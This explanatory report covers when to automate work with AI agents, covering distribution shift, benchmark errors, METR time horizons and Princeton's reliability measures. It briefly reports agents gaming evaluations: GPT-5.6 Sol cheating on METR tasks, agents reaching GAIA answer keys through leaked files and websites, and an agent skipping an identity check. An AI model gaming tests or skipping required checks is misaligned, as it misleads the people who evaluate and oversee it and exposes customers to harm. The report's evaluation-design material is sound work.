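# Deciding when to deploy AI in changing work environments

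## What changes in a workplace, and why does it matter to an AI system?

An organisation that adopts an AI system has to decide how much work the system will complete without a person. It bases this decision on how many cases the system gets right in a test, and then relies on that result for months. Meanwhile, the software, prices, rules and customers keep changing. A good score on last spring's cases is evidence about this winter's cases only to the extent that the two sets are similar.

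The systems discussed here are mostly agents. An agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that carries out several steps and uses software tools to do things like look up a booking, send a message or issue a payment. Each deployment decision covers one workflow. A workflow is a recurring type of work with its own inputs, steps, tools, rules and standard of success. An agent may be suitable for refunds on simple return tickets but not for group bookings, so a single decision about all of "customer service" would be of little use.

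*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) considers several ways to divide decisions between an AI system and people. The paper covers yes-or-no classification, such as judging whether a statement is true, but the options carry over to most workflows. A travel company that receives refund and rebooking requests has four such options.

| Option | What happens to a request |
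|---|---|
| Full automation | The agent settles every request, and no person sees it first. |
| Automation with escalation | The agent settles some requests and passes the others to staff. |
| AI as adviser | The agent drafts an answer, and a member of staff decides. |
| People alone | Staff settle the request without the agent. |

Automation with escalation needs an oversight policy, a rule for which cases the agent finishes alone and which it escalates, or passes to a person. A common policy uses a confidence score, the system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and escalates every case below some threshold. Agarwal and colleagues assume that these scores are calibrated, meaning that nine in ten cases with a score of 0.9 turn out right. A company can check this on past cases. If the work then changes, the scores may stop matching the real success rate. If they do, the company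 loses both accuracy and its means of identifying doubtful cases.

The travel company and its figures are invented. Its agent handles 10,000 requests a month. For each one, it reads the customer's message, looks up the booking, finds the rule that applies, works out the amount and calls the payment tool. The set-up resembles the airline part of *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test in which an agent changes, cancels and refunds flights under a written policy whose terms vary with membership tier and cabin class. The policy in its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), requires the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit yes before altering a booking, to refuse requests that break the policy, and to transfer anything outside its powers to a human. A mistake in this kind of work has already reached a tribunal, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, after the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong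 information about bereavement fares.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, and testers usually measure it as average success on a set of tasks. Reliability is how dependably the system does the work. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines it as engineers do for pumps or aircraft parts, as performing the intended function over a stated period and under stated operating conditions. According to the paper, a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the stated conditions within which the system may be used) and documented evidence, which holds only while those conditions stay materially the same. The paper also counts it as a success when a system finds its information incomplete and escalates instead of inventing an answer, though testers who score only accuracy would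 often mark this as a miss.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) breaks reliability into four parts, drawn from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Consistency means getting the same result when a task is repeated. Robustness means continuing to work when conditions depart from normal. Predictability means that the system's confidence indicates where it will fail. Safety, which the paper defines narrowly, means that failures do limited damage.

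Two agents with the same average success rate can suit different levels of automation. Suppose that each settles 90 per cent of the travel company's 10,000 monthly requests correctly, leaving 1,000 wrong outcomes. One agent's errors are all on group bookings, so the company can send those to staff and let the agent do the rest. The other agent's errors can occur on any kind of request, and on different requests each time it runs, so staff would have to check all 10,000 to find them. Because the average success rate is the same for both agents, it would be a poor basis for choosing between full automation and keeping the agent as an adviser. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the others may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable when it works alone.

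An agent that always succeeds in a test is also perfectly consistent, so the distinction between capability and consistency doesn't matter under the test's conditions. If those conditions change, the agent may no longer always succeed, and the distinction may matter again.

### Changes in the requests and in the right answers

Machine-learning researchers describe work as pairs. Let x be everything the system receives about a case (the message, the ticket type, the payment history) and y the right outcome (refund, rebook, refuse). P(x, y) is then the probability of meeting a given request together with a given right outcome. It splits in two ways:

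P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right outcome given the request x. A distribution shift is a difference in P(x, y) between the cases a system was built or tested on and the cases it now handles. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) sorts these shifts by which factor of P(x, y) changes. Below, a prime marks the situation after the change.

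Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs:

P′(x) ≠ P(x), while P′(y | x) = P(y | x)

A storm closes two airports, and the travel company receives many more requests about missed connections and half-used tickets. The right answer to any given request stays the same, but a larger share of the requests are complicated. Suppose the agent gets 95 per cent of simple requests right and 70 per cent of complicated ones. If complicated requests make up 5 per cent of the total, its average accuracy is about 94 per cent. If the storm raises their share to 40 per cent, the average drops to 85 per cent. In a month with 10,000 requests, errors would rise from 625 to 1,500 with no change in the agent or the rules.

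Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is:

P′(y) ≠ P(y), while P′(x | y) = P(x | y)

Label shift occurs at the travel company when fraud becomes more common but fraudulent claims look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of an epidemic, in which the illness produces the same symptoms as before, but a cough becomes stronger evidence of it because more people are ill. The same arithmetic applies to refunds. If 1 per cent of claims are fraudulent, and new accounts make half of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones, then about 9 per cent of claims from new accounts are fraudulent. If fraud rises to 5 per cent of all claims, that figure rises to about 34 per cent. A system that still uses the 9 per cent figure will approve claims that staff should review.

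As the example shows, P(y | x) also changes under label shift, so the categories are less separate than their formulas suggest. They are still worth distinguishing because they call for different fixes. Lipton and colleagues show that if only the base rates have changed, one can estimate the new rates from the classifier's outputs on current cases, without knowing the correct answers for those cases. The classifier's pattern of errors on the old cases must be known and must separate the outcomes well enough.

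Concept drift is a change in the right answer for the same input:

P′(y | x) ≠ P(y | x)

On 1 March the travel company starts to pay cash for cancellations that used to earn a voucher. The same message about the same ticket now has a different correct outcome. Guan and colleagues give a medical example, in which a new clinical guideline changes the label the same patient receives. Skill with the old cases does not help, and the change may not show in the incoming requests, which can look exactly as they did in February.

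Real events mix these types of change. If the company also waives its rebooking fees during the storm, covariate shift and concept drift occur together. The terms are also used inconsistently. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), an overview of the field, lists "concept shift" as a name for both a change in P(y | x) and any sudden change.

### Changes that come with agents

An agent depends on other people's software, so its work can change even when the customers and rules stay the same. Suppose a supplier renames a field in the booking system from "refundable" to "fare_refundable". The agent's lookup tool finds nothing under the old name and returns a blank. The agent interprets the blank as "no" and refuses refunds to customers with refundable tickets. This is a silent failure, a wrong result that raises no error and looks acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues treat renamed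 parameters, reordered fields and new date formats as tests of robustness because these changes don't affect what the data mean.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates the true value x from the recorded value x*, and locates faults of this sort in P(x* | x), which describes how a data pipeline turns facts into records. On a dashboard, the renamed field could look as though travellers had switched to cheap, non-refundable fares. It could also look like concept drift, because the link between the *recorded* ticket type and the right outcome has changed. In either case, somebody has to repair the field, and retraining the system would be the wrong response.

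The model itself can change too. Customers of an AI vendor often request a model by an alias, a general name that the vendor can switch to a newer version at any time. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) contrasts the alias "gpt-4o" with the dated name "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which fixes one version. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, record that DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive models since May 2024. All nine vendors in their survey offer dated or versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which version each alias currently refers to.

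A dated name is a sensible but incomplete precaution. Vendors can also change the hidden instructions, safety filters and request routing around a model, and Abraham and Bucknall count an undisclosed change of that kind as a silent update even if the model's weights stay the same. In such a case, the travel company's P(x, y) is unchanged, but the agent responds differently to x. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists the likely symptoms as lower accuracy, refusals of requests that the system used to accept, and output that the next piece of software cannot read.

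Finally, customers react to the agent. Once travellers learn that they can file a claim in thirty seconds without waiting on the phone, more of them will claim small sums. Once forum users work out which wording tends to produce a refund, others will copy it. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, named this general phenomenon in machine learning. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that appears after someone deploys the model θ. This distribution can change even when nobody is deliberately gaming the system. In their example, a navigation system recommends a good route, and drivers congest it by following the advice.

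This makes any test before launch less reliable. The company's archive contains requests from when people answered them, and the requests customers will send to an agent do not exist until the agent is in use. Retraining on those new requests does not guarantee a solution, because customers may respond differently again to the retrained system.

### Telling a system about a new rule

When a rule changes, owners of older predictive models have to respond differently from owners of language models. A conventional classifier learns from past requests and their outcomes. If the company paid vouchers throughout the period those requests cover, the classifier stores the voucher rule only as a pattern in its parameters, which nobody can edit directly. After 1 March, the company has to gather or construct cases with the new outcomes and retrain the classifier.

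A language model can take the text of the current policy, r, as part of its input. The right outcome then depends on x and r together, and P(y | x, r) can stay the same while r changes. A policy change that would be concept drift for the classifier is an unfamiliar input for the language model. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) includes a template for such changes, even for a model that has absorbed a policy in training. The template gives a notice that certain parts of the document have changed, then the new wording, then the customer's query. The update can take minutes, but how dependably a given model follows the new wording needs to be measured separately.

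Staff hear about a new refund rule in a meeting or from a colleague, but an AI agent receives only the information its maintainers give it, so someone has to tell it about the change. The rule probably also sits in several places: the agent's instructions, a help page it retrieves, and the code of the refund tool. If the company updates one and forgets another, the agent may follow the old rule even though it is working properly. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who accepts it, although no single component has failed on its own.

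*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) formalises this distinction by separating the specified policy, the text the agent has, from the required policy, what the organisation wants. Breaking the specified policy is an execution failure, while following it and still doing the wrong thing exposes a gap between the two policies. In the paper's example, an airline rule offers $50 if a flight is delayed *and* the customer asks to change it. The airline meant to compensate anyone whose flight was late, so an agent that follows the rule literally refuses to compensate passengers who only report the delay.

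A better model would not fix that failure, and it might apply the faulty text more strictly. A test might also miss it, because testers who mark answers against the written policy will mark the agent correct. It therefore makes sense for a company investigating a wrong refund to check which rule the agent was given before concluding that the agent cannot do the work.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

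The pace of a change affects how long old test results are misleading. A sudden change, such as a renamed field, replaces one state with another at once. In a gradual change, the new state replaces the old one in a growing share of cases. Researchers often add incremental change, a slow shift with no clear boundary. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives credit-card fraud patterns as an example. Guan and colleagues note that an abrupt decline shows up as a sharp drop, while a gradual one may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring.

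Work may change gradually even when a policy sets a single start date. If the cash rule covers only tickets sold from 1 March, the agent will handle both old and new tickets for months and must apply a different rule to each. If the rule covers every cancellation from that day, the company also has to decide what happens to requests already open. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021), which covers the same patterns in business processes, defines sudden drift as a change in which the new version of a process also takes over all ongoing cases.

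Recurring change returns an organisation to conditions it has seen before, and the same survey gives seasonal influence as an example. The travel company's winter storms and summer holidays are changes of this kind. A test on requests from April to June covers neither, however many requests it includes. Last January's records are a fair guide to next January if the company has kept them and the rules have not changed since.

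## What do capability tests tell an organisation, and what do they miss?

A capability test needs a set of tasks, an environment in which the agent does them, and a rule for marking the results. In the airline part of τ-bench, the tasks are customer requests, the environment is a simulated booking system with a simulated customer, and testers compare what the agent did with an answer key. The score is the share of tasks the agent completes. From this score alone, an employer can judge only how the agent would do on similar tasks in the same environment, under the same marking rule. Any broader conclusion is an inference, and how safe it is depends on details that rarely appear next to the score.

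### How testers mark professional work

Some tasks have a single right answer, so a program can mark them. The questions in GAIA, a test of general assistants, require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, but each has one answer that is checked against a key.

Much office work has no answer key, so test designers rely on human judges. In GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, people from the relevant occupation compare an AI system's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. A high win rate is a good reason to try the system for first drafts. It is weaker evidence for sending the drafts out unread, because a judge can prefer the better of two reports even if it contains an expensive mistake. The Remote Labor Index, also from 2025, uses whole freelance projects, and its judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. A good score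 would support commissioning similar projects from an agent, but it would be little evidence that the agent can do different work, such as handling refunds.

Designers also have to decide whether to give credit for part of a task. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an independent guide to agent tests, shows that an agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes a chain of twenty steps only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. The agent would score 95 per cent if it got credit for each step, but 36 per cent if it got credit only for finished tasks. The travel company should care mostly about the second figure, because a refund for the wrong amount is wrong even if the agent found the right booking and applied the right rule. Partial credit is useful for finding the step that somebody needs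 to repair or take over.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit, measures an AI agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success, and the 80 per cent horizon is defined in the same way. Both horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

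The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length. If t is the time a person needs and h₅₀ is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h₅₀)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80 per cent horizon:

h₈₀ = h₅₀ / 4^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. If β is 0.6, it is about a tenth. A gentle slope means that the agent fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some long ones, so a stricter success rate rules out most of the longer tasks. Metavert reproduces these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026 (the ratios are simple division):

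| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50 per cent horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80 per cent horizon. The difference at 80 per cent may be due to chance, since the 95 per cent intervals overlap almost completely (27 to 170 minutes and 52 to 159 minutes). Still, an employer who compared only the 50 per cent horizons would wrongly think the choice between the models was obvious.

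Most employers would want a success rate well above 80 per cent. Extending the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99 per cent gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. This estimate is unreliable, and METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon for any model. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. But the calculation does show that a twelve-hour horizon implies little about near-certain success.

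An 80 per cent horizon of 70 minutes means roughly that the agent will complete four in five self-contained software tasks that take a capable newcomer 70 minutes. METR's professionals come to each task with little background, much like new hires or outside contractors, and an employee who knows the code would often need less time. METR expects horizons to differ greatly between fields, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. A horizon is good for comparing models and following progress, but the travel company can't use it to determine whether an agent will apply a fare rule correctly, even though a clerk needs only four minutes to do so.

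The measure has also become harder to use at the top of its range. METR (2026) reported in February that even its enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated, and it now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, as Metavert notes. A separate problem arose in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the model cheated on some tasks. Its 50 per cent horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It is therefore useful for a buyer to ask a vendor how it counted runs in which the agent got past the marking program without doing the work.

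### Errors in the tests

Errors in a test can change a score more than a new model does. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University used only 26 of the 50 tasks in the original airline part of τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* entry for the cleaned set, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, others required the agent to cancel flights that the written policy forbids it to cancel, and some tasks asked for actions on dates already past.

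An agent that follows the policy will fail a task if the answer key violates that policy. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at its "xhigh" setting, scored 51.6 per cent in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* and 67.7 per cent in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. This implies that it passed only about a third of its attempts at the tasks excluded from the clean version. Some of those tasks may also have been harder, so bad marking may not explain all of the 16-point difference. The calibration score also rose, from 0.68 to 0.81. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this is to be expected, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key marks it wrong.

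Errors can also make a score too high. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard, describes three ways agents could reach the GAIA answers during testing. The folder an agent worked in held a file with the correct answer. The file paths contained the benchmark's name, which revealed that the agent was taking a known test. Agents browsing the web often went straight to sites that host copies of the answers. During the same audit, the team also found that a missing software import lowered scores by making the agent fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet.

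People found these faults by auditing the tasks and the software around the agents. The faults are not visible in a percentage score. An organisation that relies on a published score should therefore check whether anyone has audited the test, and it should expect similar errors in its own tests.

### What an average hides

Even with a sound test, an average combines different patterns of failure. Two measures separate them. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If the agent's chance on a task is p and its attempts are independent, then for that task

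pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

and testers average the results over all tasks. Suppose that one agent has a 90 per cent chance on every task, and that another always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth.

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | nearly 100% | 43% |
| Always solves the same 90% of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |

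The first agent scores better on pass@8 and much worse on pass^8. Pass@k is the relevant measure when somebody can recognise a good attempt and the bad ones do little harm. For example, a programmer with a thorough set of automatic tests can let the agent try eight times and keep the version that passes. The travel company cannot rely on retries, because the money is gone after the first attempt.

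Pass^k matters to the travel company even though each customer's request goes through the agent only once, because many customers are in the same position. If eight of them hold the same ticket and send the same request, the first agent treats all eight correctly 43 per cent of the time. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two. They point out that such unequal treatment can damage the company's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

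Real agents fall between the two rows of the table. METR examined a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest. A company can automate the kinds of task on which the agent always succeeds and withhold the kinds on which it always fails, provided it can tell them apart in advance. The tasks with varying results are harder to decide on, because one successful trial is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

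### Measuring reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues go beyond the average by giving formulas for the four parts of reliability set out earlier: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

For consistency, testers run each of T tasks several times. Let p̂ₜ be the share of runs on task t that succeed. Outcome consistency is then

C_out = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

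A task scores 1 for consistency if every run ends the same way, 0 if half the runs succeed, and 0.36 if four in five do. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five scored the same as half. Princeton has since corrected the formula, and consistency figures quoted from the preprint are too low. The framework also scores whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money in each run.

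Testers measure robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its ordinary accuracy, and they cap the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80 to 72 per cent when customers reword their requests scores 0.9. The testers also tried tool faults and changes of format, but agents meet other kinds of change in use.

Predictability has two components, and both use the agent's confidence scores. For calibration, testers sort N cases into groups with similar confidence. In group b there are n_b cases, with mean confidence c̄_b and actual success rate ȳ_b. The score is

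P_cal = 1 − Σ_b (n_b / N) · |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right. Testers take every possible pair of one success and one failure, and count the pairs in which the success had the higher confidence:

P_AUROC = (pairs in which the success has higher confidence) / (n_succ · n_fail)

Here n_succ and n_fail are the numbers of successes and failures. Confidence scores that carry no information give about 0.5.

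An agent's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still be useless for deciding which cases to escalate. Suppose the travel company's agent reports 0.9 confidence on each of the month's 10,000 requests and gets 90 per cent of them right. Its calibration is perfect, but 1,000 of its answers are wrong. If staff have time to check 2,000 requests, they can only choose at random, because all the scores are the same, and they will find about 200 of the errors. If the agent had given every wrong answer a lower score than every right one, staff would find all 1,000 errors by checking the 2,000 requests with the lowest scores.

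The framework's overall predictability score is the Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). It is meant to reward both calibration and discrimination. But an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 0.9 confidence would score 0.91, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. A company that plans to use confidence to decide which cases to escalate should therefore measure discrimination separately.

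Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are. S_comp is the share of tasks with no violation. S_harm is 1 minus the average severity of the violations, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The combined score is

R_saf = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm)

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging could conceal rare disasters. The safety score can similarly obscure how often a model breaks rules. In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model has a safety score of 0.96, but its compliance score is 0.936, so it broke at least one rule in about 6 per cent of cases. At that rate, the travel company would have about 640 cases with violations a month.

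### What the Princeton tests found

The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 verified airline tasks, running each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature (the amount of deliberate randomness in its output) to zero, so most of the variation came from other causes, such as differences in how servers group and process requests. They had another model write five rewordings of each task. In a separate test, they made tool calls fail with a probability of 20 per cent. They obtained confidence scores by asking each agent to rate its own work from 0 to 100 after it had finished. This method is cruder than some research methods, but any customer of a commercial model can use it.

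Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. These two and Gemini 3.5 Flash are among the newest models on the dashboard, which has no results for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

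Calibration improved most clearly, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks, from a low base, but not on GAIA. Consistency changed little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which matters to anyone who has to audit what they did.

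Most agents coped well with failed tool calls and changed formats, but surprisingly, some lost a good deal of accuracy when testers only reworded the instructions. The losses were larger on GAIA, where agents search the open web and a slightly different reading of a request can start a different search altogether. In a booking system, a reworded request still leads to one of a few possible actions. This is mildly encouraging for the travel company, whose agent works with a small set of tools. The safety results are less encouraging because, although the newest models broke fewer rules, wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

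Accuracy can improve much more than consistency from one model to another, as the airline tasks show. GPT-5.2 completed 60.3 per cent of them in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and GPT-5.5 completed 79.5 per cent, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. On 26 tasks, a score of 0.83 means about five to seven had mixed results, so the outcome for a customer with one of those requests would still depend on chance. Discrimination rose from 0.57, which is close to guessing, to 0.72. The type of work mattered at least as much as the model. Princeton's *Agent* entry for GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA.

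There are two reasons to be careful with the claim that reliability has lagged behind accuracy. First, the overall reliability score had little room to rise, because even weak agents did well on the tool-fault and format tests. The least accurate agent on the dashboard completes 17 per cent of tasks and has a reliability score of 0.69, while the top-ranked agent completes 75 per cent and scores 0.87. Second, an agent that always fails scores high on outcome consistency. In Princeton's *Benchmark* entry for GAIA, an agent with 12.9 per cent accuracy ties for the highest outcome consistency, at 0.84. As such an agent improves, it starts to succeed at some tasks some of the time, so its consistency falls even though it has become more useful. An agent's service can therefore improve while its consistency score stays flat.

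The measure is still useful, but a company should read it together with accuracy, or use pass^k, which an agent can't raise by failing every time. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and had another language model judge the safety violations. The evidence that recent models still give mixed results on identical tasks is strong, but the exact size of the gap between capability and reliability depends much more on how the researchers built their scores.

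### Would a more capable agent make this unnecessary?

A sceptic could argue that problems with agents' consistency and reported confidence are temporary, because an agent that completes every task is consistent and can accurately report full confidence every time. On this view, companies should buy the most capable model available and wait for the remaining failures to disappear.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for an agent with perfect accuracy, but not for a less accurate one. They write that current models are far from perfect on realistic tests and that researchers keep designing harder tests. When accuracy is below 100 per cent, it still matters whether an agent fails on a fixed, identifiable set of cases, as in the earlier example of group bookings.

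The point about harder tests is less persuasive for an employer than for a researcher, because refund requests don't become harder when someone publishes a harder benchmark. For a short, routine workflow, a new model may well reach a success rate at which consistency no longer matters, and the sceptic would then be right about that workflow. A company can find out only by running its own cases repeatedly. METR's results are a reason not to assume it, since METR finds very similar trends in the 50 and 80 per cent horizons and the ratio between them has not shrunk.

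Systems with nearly the same accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent. The study then added human review until each combination of agent and reviewers qualified at a target of 76 per cent. GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6 per cent, a difference of 960 reviews in 10,000 audits. The result comes from one workflow and one kind of review rule, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other work.

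Higher scores on the reliability measures are not always better. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would work poorly if it produced the same ideas every time. The travel company has no such reason to want its refunds to vary, but it may not mind if the agent sometimes looks up the booking before the rule and sometimes after.

### Building a local test set

Public tests can help a company decide which agents to try, but it needs a test made from its own refund requests to decide whether an agent can handle its refunds. Chatrath and colleagues' framework starts with a representative sample of cases from the workflow and a definition of success fixed in advance, both of which take more thought than they appear to.

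The company can start with a random sample of recent requests, which gives a fair estimate of average performance but can miss rare cases. If group bookings make up 0.5 per cent of requests, a random sample of 200 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and will probably contain no more than two. The company should collect rare and costly types of request separately, such as group bookings, bereavement claims, tickets with two airlines, and requests from customers who have already disputed a charge. Complaint records and old escalations are good places to look. How many cases each type needs depends on the reliability target.

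Because these additions distort the mix, the company has to restore the true proportions when it calculates an average. Suppose the agent gets 190 of 200 ordinary requests right and 20 of 40 group bookings. The raw score is 210 out of 240, or 87.5 per cent. Weighted by how common the two types really are, it is

0.995 × 95% + 0.005 × 50% ≈ 94.8%

The company should also keep the separate results. The weighted average estimates the error rate across all requests, but the 50 per cent on group bookings is a good reason to send those bookings to staff.

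Recent cases need similar attention. After the change from vouchers to cash on 1 March, thousands of February requests in the archive have recorded outcomes that are now wrong. Someone has to re-mark them under the current rule or remove them. Otherwise the company will penalise the agent for following its policy, as happened with the original airline tasks. There may be few real examples of the new rule in the first weeks after a change. Staff can then adapt old requests by changing the dates and working out the new answers, and replace them with real requests as these arrive.

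Past staff decisions are only a first draft of the answer key, because people make mistakes and sometimes grant exceptions for reasons that the file doesn't mention. It is sensible to have two experienced employees mark the difficult cases independently and discuss any they disagree on. They should mark against what the company wants to happen, since the written policy may be wrong. If they can't agree, the case probably belongs with a person, and escalation should be marked as the right answer in the test.

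When a test involves a refund, the definition of success has to cover more than the final amount. Chatrath and colleagues measure several aspects of each run, then apply a rule for which combination counts as a success. For a refund, the rule might require the correct amount, a proper identity check and the customer's explicit agreement before any change to the booking. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that skips the identity check because the caller volunteers a booking reference. The caller turns out to be the account holder, so a test that checked only the refund would pass this run, even though somebody who guessed a reference could have used the same shortcut.

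The company then runs every case in a copy of its booking system, with a dummy payment tool, and resets the system between runs so that one attempt can't affect the next. It should keep the agent from seeing the answer key or the original case file, which may contain a note of the outcome. It should run each case several times, five if it follows the Princeton design, and test some cases in more than one wording. The best source for these wordings is real customers' messages, including their spelling mistakes. For every run, the company records whether the agent succeeded, how confident it was, which rules it broke and how much harm a failure would have done. From these records it can calculate all the measures described above. Someone should also read transcripts of some successes and some failures, because an agent can pass a case by finding the answer key or fail it because a tool is broken.

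Finally, the company should divide the cases before anyone starts to improve the agent. Staff can use one part to adjust the instructions and choose a confidence threshold for escalation. Nobody should use the other part, the held-out cases, until the set-up is final. Each adjustment makes the agent fit the first part a little better, including its chance features, so the score on that part tends to be too high. For the same reason, Chatrath and colleagues freeze the rule for human review before they try it on held-out cases. If the team changes the instructions after a disappointing result, those cases have become part of the development work, and the next version needs fresh ones.

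## How much does performance fall when tools, data and rules change?

A test of the travel company's agent covers the booking tools as they were that day. How soon the result goes out of date depends partly on how often other people change those tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tools change on MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. For each tool, the server supplies a name, a plain-language description and a list of parameters (the inputs the tool accepts). An airline's server might offer tools for finding flights, reading fare rules and changing a booking.

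The team checked 1,869 public servers every week for three months. In the first week 72.7 per cent worked, and in the twelfth 52.0 per cent did. The team also compared successive versions of 515 servers that users can download. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the initial tools and withdrawn another 22.1 per cent, or 54.6 per cent in all. Later versions also tended to have more tools, more parameters and longer descriptions.

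Company systems may not change this fast. The weekly checks covered a public hosting site, which presumably includes abandoned hobby projects, and more than a quarter of the servers were already out of order in the first week. An airline that sells tickets through its booking system has a strong reason to keep it running. But Liu and colleagues note that servers which require an access key usually get more frequent updates, because companies maintain them. A company should probably expect fewer tools to stop working than these figures suggest, but not necessarily fewer to change. The 54.6 per cent figure also doesn't cover a fixed period, so nobody can convert it to a monthly rate. The travel company would learn more by counting the changes in its own suppliers' release notes over the past year.

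### The same tasks with altered tools

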